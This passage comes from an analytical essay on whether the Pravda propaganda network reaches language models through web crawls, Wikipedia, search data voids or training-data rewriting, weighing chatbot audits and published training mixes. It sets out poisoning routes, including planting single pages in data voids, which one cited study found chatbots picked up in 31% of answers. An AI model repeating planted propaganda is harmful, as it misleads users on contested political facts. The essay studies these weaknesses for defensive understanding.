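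DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had probably started rating the domain as more valuable. If so, the sites that linked to the network may have contributed to the higher rating.

Still, 40,000 pages is small compared with the roughly 2 billion in each monthly crawl, and with what the network publishes. The main English site had produced 2.4 million articles by October 2026. Even if it had published only half of them by November 2025, Common Crawl would have captured about 3% of that half. DFRLab's figures also show the site growing much faster than Common Crawl's copy of it.

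DFRLab and CheckFirst found 133 links to the network on English Wikipedia, so Common Crawl holds about 300 of the network's English articles for each link. In the ambulance example, filters kept 2% of propaganda articles and the developer repeated Wikipedia three times. A rough calculation at those invented rates gives the 40,000 articles a weight of 800 and the 133 Wikipedia passages a weight of 399, before any allowance for credence. If filters kept only 1% of the articles, the two routes would be about equal. The calculation also treats every link and every article as carrying a false claim, which is certainly wrong for both. It shows only that the network's huge output doesn't guarantee a large lead for direct crawling.

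Nobody has yet shown that a model learned anything from those 40,000 pages. Llama 3.1 405B Base, the model DFRLab tested, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. The recitation tests therefore used older propaganda, and the model reproduced the RT article, which had 17 archived copies, but none of the Doppelgänger material. If repetition made the difference, the Pravda network's total article count is a poor measure of its influence, because it doesn't show how often Common Crawl archived each article.

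DFRLab also acknowledges that developers' own filters may keep archived pages out of a model, and that its test model is about two generations behind the leading ones. It still writes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters important to Russian foreign policy. That claim goes beyond its evidence, at least for English, where reporting from other sources is plentiful.

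The Chinese results don't transfer easily to the Pravda network. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have most influence when they produce a lot of text, phrase their main ideas consistently, and write in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. The network produces a lot of text, but it spreads it across 47 languages, many of which, including English, have plenty of competing sources. Its machine translations may also be worded less consistently than an official script that many newspapers print.

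Developers can also remove the network's sites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, and then filtering the remaining Russian text by topic. Removing named sites is much easier than removing Chinese state text from thousands of unrelated sites. But it only works if developers do it, and DFRLab expects smaller companies and developers of open models to be the least careful.

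### Reputable sites that refuse crawlers

How much propaganda matters also depends on how much reliable text a model trains on, and many reputable publishers no longer want AI companies to have theirs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler.

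If the crawler obeyed every request and all the sites were the same size, these exclusions would nearly double the ratio of text from misinformation sites to text from reputable news sites. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether crawlers complied, although they cite earlier research suggesting that the major ones generally do.

Some sites also refuse to send pages to crawlers, and the two groups differed less in this. When the researchers made requests under the name of ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic crawler's name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The robots.txt figures alone may therefore overstate how open misinformation sites are.

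Li and colleagues' audit suggests that these exclusions have already changed the training text. The government-controlled share of English state-media pages in FineWeb rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steepest rise began in 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling. Part of the rise occurs because they applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings class Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

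The 93% figure mostly reflects a decline in independent state media rather than a large increase in government propaganda. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying those figures by the controlled outlets' share of state media gives about 0.14% of all English pages for controlled outlets in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, while independent state media fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. A model trained on the latest crawl would therefore get only slightly more government-controlled news than one trained on the earliest, but hardly any from broadcasters such as the BBC.

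More publishers have since restricted access. In June 2026, Southern reported that Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only approved ones (*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, 2026). The same month, US digital publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying their pages and to delete those it already had (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* adopted a similar blocking default in November (Deck, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, 2026).

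This trend probably increases the share of propaganda that arrives directly. A newspaper that blocks crawlers can't pass a Pravda story on to a model in training, but its reporting can't help correct one either. Developers who depend on Common Crawl will probably lose the most, because large developers can negotiate access to such newspapers. Wikipedia will also make up more of the reliable text left to those who rely on Common Crawl, so a false claim in one of its articles could do more harm than it does now.

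## The view that gaps in coverage explain most failures

Some researchers doubt that either route has much effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin disinformation, and that they cite propaganda sites mostly because no reliable outlet has covered the subject. They call such a subject a data void, a term from Golebiewski and boyd's work on search engines. If they are right, the Pravda network's millions of articles matter mainly for the few questions that reliable outlets have not covered.

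### Two audits of the same network

Their paper was partly a reply to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had carried. For each story, they asked each chatbot a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the story was true, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

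In their audit on 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four separate runs each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots cited the network than in how often they repeated its claims. About 12% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit linked to the network, compared with 8% in the later audit. Since the chatbots were finding the network's pages at roughly similar rates, most of the gap in repetition rates, 33% compared with 5%, must come from how the researchers asked their questions, which chatbots they chose and how they scored the answers.

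Wording probably explains a lot of the difference between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbot to begin its answer with yes or no. Wording made a large difference when NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, in French in 2026. Le Chat repeated one of ten false claims in reply to neutral questions, seven in reply to leading questions and nine in reply to malign prompts.

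In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts by saying that some users do have an agenda. That is a fair reason to include them in a test of misuse. But a user who tells a chatbot to write up a false story has already supplied the story, so the answer is weak evidence that the Pravda network put it into the model.

Scoring also matters, though perhaps less than the critics suggest. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues count only answers that confirm the claim. Of the 30 answers in their audit that cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim, ten described conflicting reports and ten described the claim as unverified. Counting all 20 as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. Counting other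 cautious answers, with no Pravda link, might raise it further. NewsGuard's published rules treat answers that flag a claim as disinformation as debunks, although Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of grouping them with answers that repeat the claim.

The choice of claims explains less. Three of the 13 questions concerned falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, such as whether US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine. Even if all 21 failures came from the other ten questions, the failure rate on those ten would be under 7%. The choice of chatbots may explain more, since NewsGuard included several smaller products. In its August 2025 audit of general news claims, covered in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Inflection's chatbot gave false information 57% of the time and Perplexity 47%, compared with 17% for Gemini.

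The later audit is much easier to check because Alyukov and colleagues published every question and deposited their materials in a public archive. NewsGuard published examples and combined totals, without scores for individual chatbots. It also sells protection against the problem it measures. NewsGuard has reported that leading chatbots repeated false narratives on 20% of 30 prompts, while a model using NewsGuard's data feeds did so on none. This commercial interest doesn't make the 33% figure wrong, but the figure is best read as a failure rate under pressure across a wide range of products, not as the chance that an ordinary user gets a false answer.

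### How a data void produces a false answer

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether the mayor of a Baltic port sold the town's ambulances. The model probably learned nothing about this in training, so it runs a search. The sale never took place, so no newspaper has written about it, and the only matching pages are on propaganda sites. With only those pages to go on, the model may repeat the story, report it with a warning, or reject it because the sources look unreliable. A search on whether Russia invaded Ukraine would have returned plenty of reliable pages.

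A false answer reaches a user only if the question is very specific, the subject is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Alyukov and colleagues think this combination is rare in normal use. They also warn that exaggerating the danger does harm, because the people behind Kremlin operations like to inflate their own influence, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news.

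This view can be tested. If it is right, models should cite the Pravda network mostly on obscure claims, and should do so less once reliable outlets cover the subject. The number of articles the network publishes should matter much less than whether it has published anything on the claim.

### Which questions led to Pravda sites

An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), lists the citations question by question. They are grouped by type below.

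| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 | 13% |

The data void account predicts this pattern, but the 416 answers provide less evidence than they might seem to. All 34 citations came from five combinations of question and chatbot. Copilot cited the network on four questions, three of them in all eight runs, and Grok-2 cited it on one. Repeating a question mostly repeated the same search. The sample also included only three well-known claims. Even if chatbots cited the network on half of all such claims, a sample of three would contain no citations one time in eight.

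Obscurity can't fully explain the failures. Two of the five obscure questions produced no citations, including one about NATO generals supposedly killed by a missile in Sumy. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, although they faced the same gaps in coverage as Copilot. Something in Copilot's search or its choice of sources evidently made a difference.

Alyukov and colleagues also didn't measure how much reliable coverage each claim had. They wrote the obscure questions to match particular Pravda stories, so a search engine might have returned those stories because the wording matched, even where a reliable page existed.

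A larger problem for this view is that 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim had no Pravda link. Fourteen of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited the network. The 17 answers without a link might have come from other websites or from training data, or the chatbots might have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely, because different chatbots gave the same false answers and none made up web addresses. But their test of the data void account explains only where Pravda citations appear, not most of the false answers.

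### What happens when reliable coverage appears

Some evidence suggests that coverage helps. In a November 2025 post for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the researcher Alena Radina described asking ChatGPT and Copilot about two of NewsGuard's claims, the Truth Social story and a story that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard similarly says that later researchers can't reproduce its results because debunks appear and chatbots begin to cite them.

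The change isn't always quick. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the Azov video was staged, but Grok-2 still cited Pravda sites on that claim in six of eight runs in late April. Radina's test was also informal and used different chatbots, which developers had updated in the meantime.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint, examines 2,268 answers that four leading models gave about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also get more news coverage, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. The models also echoed the vocabulary of published corrections available when they were trained, which suggests that gaps in training data can matter as well as gaps in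 search results.

### A single page can be enough

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether volume matters. The researchers set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. In total, 31% of answers used the planted page's content or linked to it, and nearly all of these did both. Only 26.8% of those answers carried a warning.

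This supports the data void account's claim that a single page can be enough. At least for search, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a propagandist needs to flood the web. But the rate depended considerably on where the page appeared. It was 42.3% on older, established domains and on new ones that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand, so it must have been much lower on new domains left for search engines to discover. The experiment also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so it shows that a void can be enough for an attack to succeed, but not how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

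### Audits from 2026

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest audit so far. It collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question was about one of them, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but far less often than reliable news sources. Compared with the 13-question audit, this is much stronger evidence that most people asking about the war will get a sound answer.

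NewsGuard's recent results are also less alarming when others help design the test. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Half the questions were neutral, half were leading, and none was malign. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. By contrast, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a repetition rate above 28% across 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims about news topics.

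Researchers who choose harder questions find higher failure rates. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used the material without naming its source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

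GDI built its questions entirely from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Most of these answers attributed the claim to somebody or added a warning, but 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all the answers each model gave about such claims. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes answered yes, sometimes reported it as a Russian claim, and at least once found no evidence for it.

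These rates rise as the questions move from ordinary news to deliberately chosen gaps, which fits the data void account. The comparison is loose because the audits used different models and counted different things. One GDI result fits the account less well. When GDI's researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number agreeing with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but if the listed pages had been the main cause of the agreement, excluding them should have reduced it.

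### Voids made on purpose

NewsGuard doesn't reject the data void explanation. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, argued for it in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and ISD also pointed to gaps in coverage after testing how often chatbots cite Russian state media. The dispute is over whether a data void is an alternative explanation to manipulation.

In *AI and Data Voids*, written for NewsGuard, Sadeghi (2025) argues that propagandists exploit data voids deliberately. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Because nobody had written about this imaginary man before, only the propaganda was available, and several chatbots repeated it. Sadeghi also reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had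 stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites.

Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could aim at gaps in coverage, but they doubt that the Pravda network does. It translates everything its sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. This is a reasonable point about intent, but the network could still do harm, because publishing thousands of articles a day will fill many gaps by accident. VIGINUM found, for example, that the network's French site ranked first for some narrow searches.

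The distinction between information gaps and manipulation is weaker still for invented events. Every fabricated story starts with a gap in coverage, since only its inventor has written about it, and the gap lasts until someone publishes a denial. The paper's subtitle, "Information gaps, not manipulation", is therefore a false choice for this kind of story, because the gap is why the manipulation works.

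Chatbots can also lack good coverage that a human reader would find, because many reputable newspapers block AI crawlers. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) adds that others are behind paywalls, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free. More journalism would not fill that kind of gap unless chatbots could read it.

### Training and other languages

An audit of chatbots that can search is weak evidence of what models learn in training. The April 2025 audit let each chatbot decide whether to search, so we can't tell which answers came from the model's weights. Common Crawl had also archived hardly any of the Pravda network's English articles before November 2024, so models released by April 2025 had probably been trained on very few of them from that archive. Their resistance to the network gives us almost no evidence about models trained since.

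These audits would also not detect the kind of effect Waight and colleagues measured. A chatbot can correctly deny that Zelenskyy banned Truth Social and still describe a government more favourably than it would have without state news in its training data.

Another limit is that Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, where reliable coverage is most plentiful. Sadeghi reports that the leading chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and that other testers found them especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages. Under the data void account, small languages should have more voids, so an English audit probably understates the problem in other languages.

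The effect of language isn't always predictable, however. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models built on the same base but adapted for different linguistic communities. When the models were asked in Russian about ten contested wartime narratives, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one resisted it most. A gap in coverage doesn't obviously explain that result, which suggests that later training can also change how a model handles propaganda.

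### When an intermediary would matter most

If the data void account is broadly right, a trusted intermediary matters most when it has the only reputable page on a subject, as Wikipedia might for a small Baltic port. The total number of Pravda links on Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to harm. It would be more useful to count the links that support claims no other reputable page addresses.

Guerra and colleagues' experiment shows that propaganda can get into an answer without an intermediary, though an intermediary might still change what the answer says. When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian claim but warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. If a Wikipedia article had repeated the claim, Claude would have found what looked like confirmation and might have dropped the warning. An accurate Wikipedia article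 on the village could also have given it grounds to reject the claim outright.

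## How much extra weight training gives to Wikipedia

People who think trusted intermediaries do more harm than direct crawling expect developers to repeat Wikipedia in training, as the developer in the ambulance example did by using three copies. According to the training mixes that a few developers have published, this was true of GPT-3 in 2020 but is barely true of pretraining now. Wikipedia has regained weight in midtraining, however, where developers use text that other models have written from its articles.

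### From GPT-3 to Olmo 3

The most useful figure is the number of epochs, or how many times the model sees an average passage from a source:

average times seen = tokens used in training ÷ tokens available

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 0.44 of a pass through filtered text from Common Crawl. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA reports 2.45 passes through Wikipedia and 1.10 through its main Common Crawl source.

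In its next two models, the Allen Institute treated Wikipedia much more like other text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, of which 3.7 billion came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was trained on every source in the mix once. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 2.51 billion of their 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion tokens in their pool of web pages.

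| Model | Wikipedia passage, average times seen | Web passage, average times seen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.4 | 0.44 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA | 2.45 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, pretraining | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.2 |

The Olmo 3 averages don't show that documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks were also more likely to be included at all. About 64% of them contributed something to pretraining, compared with 33% of the pooled web pages. More than a third of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents were still left out.

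Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pool of web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages in each topic by a quality score. They dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A page in the top group could therefore appear about ten times as often as the average Wikipedia passage. Olmo 3 still upweights some text, but for web text the weight depends on each page's score, not the site's reputation. A newspaper report that repeated the ambulance story could be upweighted this way, and so could a propaganda article that scored well.

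The mix also gives a much larger share to science and software than the web does, which leaves less for other subjects. Propaganda is mostly about politics, so its average is probably below 0.55, although Ettinger and colleagues don't give a separate figure for political pages.

The ratio of 1.2 also compares Wikipedia only with web pages that had already passed the earlier filters and deduplication, which removed about 96% of the documents in the original crawl. Wikipedia went through much lighter cleaning, which mainly removed formatting and documents of 25 words or fewer. So in Olmo 3's pretraining, Wikipedia gets little extra weight from repetition, and its main advantage is that nearly all of it reaches the pool from which developers choose.

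In the ambulance example, the forty propaganda articles that survived the filters would have a weight of about 22 at Olmo 3's average rate for web text, while the four Wikipedia passages would have a weight of 2.7. For the two routes to be equal, the model would have to give each Wikipedia passage more than eight times as much credence as each propaganda article, compared with 3.3 times as much when there were three copies of Wikipedia.

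### Why Wikipedia's share shrank

Wikipedia supplied 3% of GPT-3's training text, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The share fell mostly because training runs grew. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3 on almost twenty times as many, while the Wikipedia text available to their developers stayed between 3 and 4 billion tokens. Even seven copies of Olmo 3's Wikipedia collection would have made up only about 0.4% of the mix.

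The way developers choose the mix has also changed. OpenAI sampled more heavily from the sources that it considered better. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used experiments, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain in detail. They train many very small models, each on a different mix, and test them on mathematics, programming and question answering. They then fit equations that predict the test results from the share of each source, and use them to choose a mix:

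minimise: average predicted error + λ × distance from the natural mix

The natural mix gives every source a share in proportion to its size, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls towards that mix. Chen and colleagues found that some pull improved the results, because small models' predictions are imperfect. They also cap how many times the developer can repeat any source, since heavy repetition makes a model worse.

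This method does not favour a source for being reliable. Wikipedia ended up with almost exactly its natural share of 0.04%. The sources that gained share were those that help with mathematics and programming.

| Source for Olmo 3 pretraining | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
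| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |

Wikipedia might have received a larger share under a set of tests with more questions about towns, politicians and recent wars. Developers who care most about programming have little reason to use such tests, so Wikipedia's good reputation is not enough reason to assume that they repeat it in training.

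Ettinger and colleagues also had a practical reason for giving Wikipedia so little space in pretraining. They judged that small sources, even valuable ones, might have no measurable effect among trillions of tokens and were better saved for midtraining.

### Wikipedia in midtraining

Midtraining uses far less text than pretraining, so a small source can make up a much larger share of it. Walsh and colleagues tried several midtraining mixes of 50 billion tokens for OLMo 2, in which Wikipedia's share ranged from 0.9% to 1.9%, compared with 0.1% in pretraining. Even the 1.9% share needed only about a quarter of the Wikipedia text they had, so it did not require repeating any. The final mixes used more Wikipedia text, with up to four copies in the longest run.

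Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, rather than a plain copy of Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write them. When they briefly trained on this material, scores on a group of question-answering tests rose by nearly two points. They then used 3 billion tokens of it, 3% of the midtraining mix.

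Those 3 billion tokens are more than the 2.51 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied in all of pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on about 1,800 tokens of general web text for every token from Wikipedia in pretraining, but only about nine for every token of text based on Wikipedia in midtraining.

The 5.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia or written from it equal about 1.5 times the original text, while the average for web pages hardly changes. Adding the two stages together raises the ratio of Wikipedia's weight to that of web pages from 1.2 to roughly 2.7. In the ambulance example, the model would then need to give the Wikipedia passages about 3.7 times as much credence, close to the 3.3 in the original calculation. The comparison is loose because a question about a passage doesn't repeat everything in it, and some questions will leave out the false sentence.

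The order of training may increase the effect. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training, which is why they took particular care to remove test questions from their midtraining data. If that also applies to factual claims, a sentence about the ambulances would affect the model more in midtraining than months earlier in pretraining.

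Developers also rewrite sources other than Wikipedia. Exercises made from Reddit discussions took up 5.9% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and another 5% came from Nemotron, a collection of questions and answers based on web pages. A propaganda site's article could in principle enter through Nemotron, but the chance is much smaller than for a Wikipedia article, because Ettinger and colleagues used about 1% of that collection and 71% of the one made from Wikipedia.

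### How rewriting can multiply one sentence

Some developers now train models entirely on rewritten text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens written by language models. Its factual material comes mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, along with 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking and other practical matters. Other parts, such as arithmetic problems and creative writing, don't depend on the articles.

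The developers divide the articles into passages. One model writes questions about each passage, with instructions that vary the difficulty, style, language and kind of person asking. A second model receives the question, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes reasoning and an answer. The process expands every passage a hundredfold. The original passages contain about 80 million tokens, so SYNTH has roughly a thousand tokens of training text for each source token.

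A false sentence can therefore turn into many different pieces of training text. Suppose the passage about the Baltic port makes ten statements, one of them about the ambulances, and SYNTH has 100 exchanges based on the passage, divided evenly between the statements. Ten exchanges would be about the ambulances. One question might be about who bought them, another about why residents were angry with the mayor, and a third might be in French. A model trained on the collection twice, as one of the SYNTH models roughly was, would be trained on the claim 20 times, about thirty times as often as Olmo 3 was trained on the average Wikipedia passage in pretraining.

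Twenty rewritten versions may also teach a model the claim better than 20 identical copies. *It's All Training* cites earlier research in which models memorised web text better when it was rewritten than when it was repeated word for word. The rewritten versions are also phrased as answers to questions, like those a chatbot gives.

In about a fifth of SYNTH's questions, the right response is to refuse, correct the user or express doubt. These examples teach the model to handle mistaken, absurd or ambiguous questions, but they don't help when the passage itself is wrong, because the answer-writing model takes its facts from the passage. That model might flag an obvious falsehood, but *It's All Training* reports no test with planted errors.

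The factual tests have the same limitation. The researchers asked their models about 500 subjects from the collection and checked each statement in the answers against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the largest model, 82% of the statements that the article either supported or contradicted were correct by this measure. If an article had contained the ambulance story, the test would have counted it as correct when a model repeated it.

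The tests show that the choice of articles strongly affects what these models know. On 600 subjects from outside the collection, the largest model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside it. When it did answer, its accuracy was 62% on outside subjects and 82% on inside ones. A similar model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time and was right on 81% of the checkable statements. A model like SYNTH's has no newspapers to learn from, so its training data would contain very little to counter a claim planted in one of the chosen articles.

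But the choice of articles also makes SYNTH hard to attack. About 50,000 of them are on Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which volunteers consider the most important, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The developers used the full text of only the 10,000 most important, and just the opening summary of the others on the list. An article on a small Baltic port would almost certainly not be included. To benefit from the rewriting, a propagandist would have to change a prominent article, often its first few paragraphs, where other editors are most likely to notice. An invented sale of ambulances would probably not last long there, but a slanted selection of true details, like the one Smallbones complained about in the article on Abkhazia and South Ossetia, might last longer.

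Other developers may draw on more of the encyclopedia. *It's All Training* mentions a project that midtrained Llama 3.1 8B on a trillion tokens of study material made from Wikipedia. That is more than 250 times the size of English Wikipedia in the Olmo collections, which has less than 4 billion tokens. If the material covered obscure articles as thoroughly as famous ones, it would greatly increase the effect of a false sentence that few editors had read.

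### What the dates rule out

The published mixes show how much weight a Wikipedia passage can have, but the models trained on them are of little use for testing whether the Pravda network has influenced anything. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, three months before the network launched its first sites in Western languages, though it could already have contained a few links to the network's older Russian-language sites. Olmo 3's main web crawl ends in December 2024, and a month earlier Common Crawl held hardly any of the network's English articles.

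Later material could have reached Olmo 3 in two ways. The first is a separate crawl that Ettinger and colleagues ran from September 2024 to June 2025 for use in midtraining. It began from hand-picked lists of valuable sites, and they kept only the best-scoring 3% of what they collected, so it is very unlikely to include the Pravda network's pages. The second is the main crawl, which may contain copies of Wikipedia articles newer than March 2023, from Wikipedia's own site or from sites that republish it. When the developers found several nearly identical pages, they kept the most recent one.

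Using an old copy of Wikipedia protects a model against later edits, but it also preserves errors that editors have since corrected. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both took their Wikipedia text from Dolma, an earlier collection by the same institute. If somebody had added the ambulance story the day before the institute's copy was made, and an editor had deleted it a week later, the story would still be in the training data more than two years later. Downloading a fresh copy for each model would remove the corrected errors but introduce some new ones.

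### Other languages

Olmo 3's developers kept only English web pages and used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. Most of the Wikipedia articles that link to the Pravda network are in Russian or Ukrainian, so those articles could not have reached Olmo 3 in their original form.

Wikipedia's share of the training text can vary greatly between languages. LLaMA's developers used Wikipedia in 20 languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, but took only English pages from Common Crawl. Wikipedia must therefore have supplied much of the model's Russian and Ukrainian training text. A passage planted in either edition would have had far fewer competing texts in its own language than one planted in English Wikipedia.

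Wikipedia can also make up a larger share of the text in a language with little text online. In *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto, a language with about 60 million speakers. Wikipedia supplied 1.1% of the words, roughly 27 times its share of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Rahman then trained a small language model on versions of the collection that each left out one group of sources, and tested how well it recognised names of people, places and organisations. Removing Wikipedia cut the score by 47%, the largest drop for any group.

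That result is weaker than it sounds because the test had only 100 training sentences, Rahman ran each comparison once, and removing some other small sources also cut the score by about a third. Recognising that a word is the name of a town is also very different from accepting a claim about the town. The experiment suggests that a small amount of encyclopedic text can matter a great deal for some tasks, but not that a Pashto chatbot would give Wikipedia's claims more weight.

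Wikipedia isn't necessarily the main influence even when it gets a larger share. In the same collection, radio news sites supplied 17.8% of the words, about 16 times as much as Wikipedia. Much of this came from broadcasters that foreign governments fund, such as Azadi Radio and Voice of America. A government that publishes news in Pashto can therefore supply far more text directly than anyone could add through Wikipedia, unless the developer repeats or rewrites the encyclopedia many times.

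### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI published the training mix for GPT-3 but no longer publishes such mixes. *It's All Training* reports that many leading laboratories have built their own collections of synthetic text, none of which is public. It also lists several recent releases that use rewritten text in some form, including models from MiniMax, Nvidia and the team behind Kimi, a Chinese chatbot.

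The published mixes are therefore an uncertain guide to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers may use Wikipedia once, repeat it a few times as OpenAI did for GPT-3, or turn each passage into hundreds of questions. In the ambulance example, the four Wikipedia passages have less weight than the 40 surviving propaganda articles in the first two cases, before any allowance for credence. In the third, they could have several times the propaganda's weight if the developer rewrites Wikipedia articles about small ports but not ordinary web pages.

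## What quality filters and deduplication let through

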